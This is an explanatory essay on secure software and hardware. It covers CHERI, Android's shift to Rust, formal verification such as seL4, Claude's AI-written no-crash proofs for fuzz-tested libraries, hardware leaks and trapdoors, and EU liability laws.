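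Old programs need few changes to run on CHERI. In 2021, Robert Watson, Ben Laurie and Alex Richardson adapted about six million lines of desktop software by changing roughly one line in 4,000. But a program usually stops when CHERI detects an error in it, which is safe on a laptop but may not be on a drone in flight. The hardware has also been slow to reach buyers. The Foresight paper described CHERI as shipping in recent Arm chips, but Arm's chip, Morello, was a prototype for researchers.

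Programmers can also avoid memory errors by using a *memory-safe language* such as Rust, which rejects most code that could cause them. Google has written much of Android's new code in such languages since about 2019, while leaving most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and to under 20 percent in 2025. By then Android had about five million lines of Rust. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in them and fixed it before release. It estimated that Rust code had about a thousandth as many of these flaws per line as its older code.

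The total fell even though the old code stayed, because programmers keep finding and fixing old flaws. If they remove a fifth of the remaining flaws each year and add no new ones, about a third are left after five years (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33).

However, memory safety would not have helped in several of the cases described earlier, because they involved mistakes that programmers can also make in memory-safe code. DJI's servers failed to check who owned a vacuum cleaner, Unitree gave all its robots the same keys, and The DAO paid out money before updating its records.

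### Proofs written by AI

Verification used to need rare experts. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 worldwide. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would make verification common because the proof checker rejects any false proof a model writes, and the model can then try again.

Ten months later, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs.

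The project turned these existing tests into proofs. Each test is a small program that passes an input to some part of a library, and testers watch for a crash. Claude instead had to prove that no input below a certain size could ever cause one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what one proof covers:

- It applies to one test program and the parts of the library that this program uses.
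- The input must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program must run as a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time.
- The proof is about compiled code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and relies on a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux.
- Under these conditions the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

A proof of this kind does not show that the library gives the right answer, so a calculator that answered 5 to every question would pass. The proof also does not cover a program that uses the library in a way the test does not, or a version compiled for the Intel or Arm processors in most computers and phones.

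Even so, the scale is new. The 180 million lines of proof are 375 times as many as seL4 needed by Fisher and colleagues' count, though seL4's proof establishes far more about each line of code. Claude also found and helped repair hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) is the source for the libexpat flaw, and it also says that Claude went further with one compression program in the Linux kernel, proving that it follows its published standard.

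Proofs could reduce the work of the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because one proof rules out a whole class of flaws that would otherwise be reported one by one. But a proof applies only to the version of the code it was written for. The seL4 team accepts a change to its kernel only if the proofs still hold or someone updates them. Small projects could do the same only if AI makes the proofs easy to update.

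### Errors outside the proof

A correct proof can fail to protect users if the specification is wrong. Suppose a lock maker proves that a hotel door opens only for cards the front desk has issued. If the specification omits "for this room", any guest could open any door. Developers can reduce this risk by proving simple facts about the specification itself, as the seL4 team did with its security properties. When AI writes both the code and the specification, a person still has to check whether the specification describes what people want.

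Flaws in verified software also concentrate in the parts that its proofs don't cover. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or made them return wrong results. The researchers found no bugs in the parts that the proofs covered.

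A test of compilers had a similar result. In 2011 John Regehr and colleagues reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including a few in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Even after about six years of computing time, the search found none of the errors in the verified part that it found in every other compiler. Verification works where engineers apply it, so attackers will look for flaws in whatever is left unverified.

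Attackers may not need to target software. Verified software can pass on false readings from a spoofed sensor, and a verified wallet would still have paid the thieves when Bybit's staff signed the wrong instruction.

### Leaks and trapdoors in hardware

Programs on the same processor share parts of it, such as the *cache*, a small, fast memory. This sharing sometimes lets one program work out another's secrets by timing its own operations. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, uses such timing leaks, which seL4's proofs do not rule out.

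Heiser proposes giving each program its own share of the cache, resetting the processor's other short-term memory at every switch between programs, and making each switch take the same time. Ordinary processors have no instruction that resets all of this memory, so Heiser's group and its partners added one to two RISC-V designs. Heiser reports that the instruction defeats all known attacks of this kind and needs almost no extra hardware, but chip makers would still have to adopt it.

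A *trapdoor*, a flaw that someone plants on purpose, is harder to rule out. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed how a single employee at a chip factory could add one. They hid a tiny component that stores a little electric charge each time a program performs an unusual operation. After enough repetitions, the component switches on and gives the program full control. Normal tests would almost never trigger it.

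The Foresight paper says it is likely that the US National Security Agency has secretly ordered Intel and AMD to build in trapdoors. It offers no direct evidence, and a company caught doing this would lose customers worldwide. But a rival government may refuse a treaty on suspicion alone.

Buyers who don't trust a chip's manufacturer can buy a chip whose circuits they arrange themselves, and choose the layout at random so that the factory cannot know where to put a trapdoor. They can also run the same calculation on chips from rival countries and compare the results. If each of two chips has a 5 percent chance of containing a trapdoor, and the makers do not cooperate, the chance that both do is 0.25 percent, and the two trapdoors would still have to produce the same false result to escape detection. The Foresight paper accepts that these methods cost far more than ordinary computing, so they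 suit a treaty inspector or a bank better than a household.

### Why secure systems spread slowly

Object capabilities date from the 1960s and 1970s, as the Foresight paper says of most of the techniques, but large-scale verification is more recent. According to Heiser, most people before 2009 thought it infeasible to prove a real kernel correct. Verification also needed better tools. Fisher and colleagues describe a test of programs that solve the kind of logic problem many proofs depend on. The best program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds on the same computer.

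Their economic argument is that the software market is not "hostile enough". A small company escapes attack because there are bigger targets, so it spends its money on new features. By the time it is large enough to attract attackers, it can afford the losses and never fixes the cause. They also expect companies to respond to a disaster by spending more on familiar methods, because managers see these as best practice and anything else as experimental.

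The market became much more hostile in 2026. If an attack costs $10,000, it isn't worth launching against a small clinic that would pay a $2,000 ransom, but it becomes profitable if AI cuts the cost to $100. Organisations have mostly responded as the Foresight paper predicted, by using AI to find and patch flaws faster in their existing systems.

Replacing weak cryptography is an exception. Anthropic and OpenAI could move to stronger cryptography years earlier than planned because NIST had published the new standards in 2024, before anyone urgently needed them. This supports the paper's advice to have a secure alternative in use before a crisis.

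Peterson and colleagues want a gradual replacement, modeled on the personal computer, which grew up alongside mainframes and eventually displaced most of them. Android's gradual move to Rust is the clearest success so far, and Boeing's helicopter shows that the approach can work on a single complicated machine.

The history of seL4 is less encouraging. It now runs in satellites, military communication devices and, since September 2024, a commercial electric car. But sixteen years after the first proof, there was still no secure operating system that ordinary people could use. Heiser had expected other programmers to build one around the kernel, but they didn't, partly because designing systems well on seL4 takes expertise that few people have.

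Heiser's group is therefore building one itself, called LionsOS. Its shared networking code has fewer than 1,000 lines, compared with about a million in Linux, and a second-year student wrote one of its drivers. In 2025 the group planned to complete the proofs within three years. LionsOS suits machines with a fixed set of components, such as cars and payment terminals. A version for general use was still in its "very early days".

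### Building codes for software

Peterson and colleagues compare gradual replacement to earthquake safety. Cities require owners to strengthen unsafe buildings whenever they renovate, instead of demolishing them. The comparison is good, but it fits awkwardly with their own distrust of central solutions, since building codes are laws, which owners follow because an inspector can stop the work.

Liability can change the calculation in the same way. Suppose a company sells a device with 10,000 lines of critical code, and verification costs $350 per line, or $3.5 million. Without verification, the device has a 10 percent chance each year of an attack that does $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $1 million a year. Verification takes 70 years to pay for itself if the company bears only 5 percent of the damage, but three and a half years if it bears all of it. If AI also cuts the cost of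 verification by 90 percent, the payback time falls to about four months.

The European Union has begun to shift these costs. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As adopted, the act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and to meet most other duties from 11 December 2027.

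A separate EU directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving the maker was careless. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

These laws would probably have improved the insecure webcams that an attacker used against Dyn. But the directive compensates only individuals, so it would have given nothing to Dyn or to the companies whose websites went offline. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require proofs, narrow permissions or memory-safe languages. A manufacturer can comply by patching quickly, the best practice that the Foresight paper argues will fail. The act may still push companies further than its drafters expected, because AI has made many more vulnerabilities known, and it is getting harder to sell a product full of old code without any known vulnerabilities.

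The Cyber Resilience Act leaves cars to separate rules and does not apply to products made exclusively for defence, so armies have to demand secure weapons themselves. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, and that contractors would then use the same skills on pacemakers and insulin pumps. Nine years later, many American weapons programmes still put off even basic security tests.

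The cost of formally verifying software need not prevent its adoption, because one proof can protect every copy. Spread over a million drones, a $3.5 million proof costs $3.50 per drone. Time is the greater difficulty. Armies in Ukraine change their drones' software every few weeks to get around new jamming, and each change to the verified part needs a new proof before the drone can fly with it.
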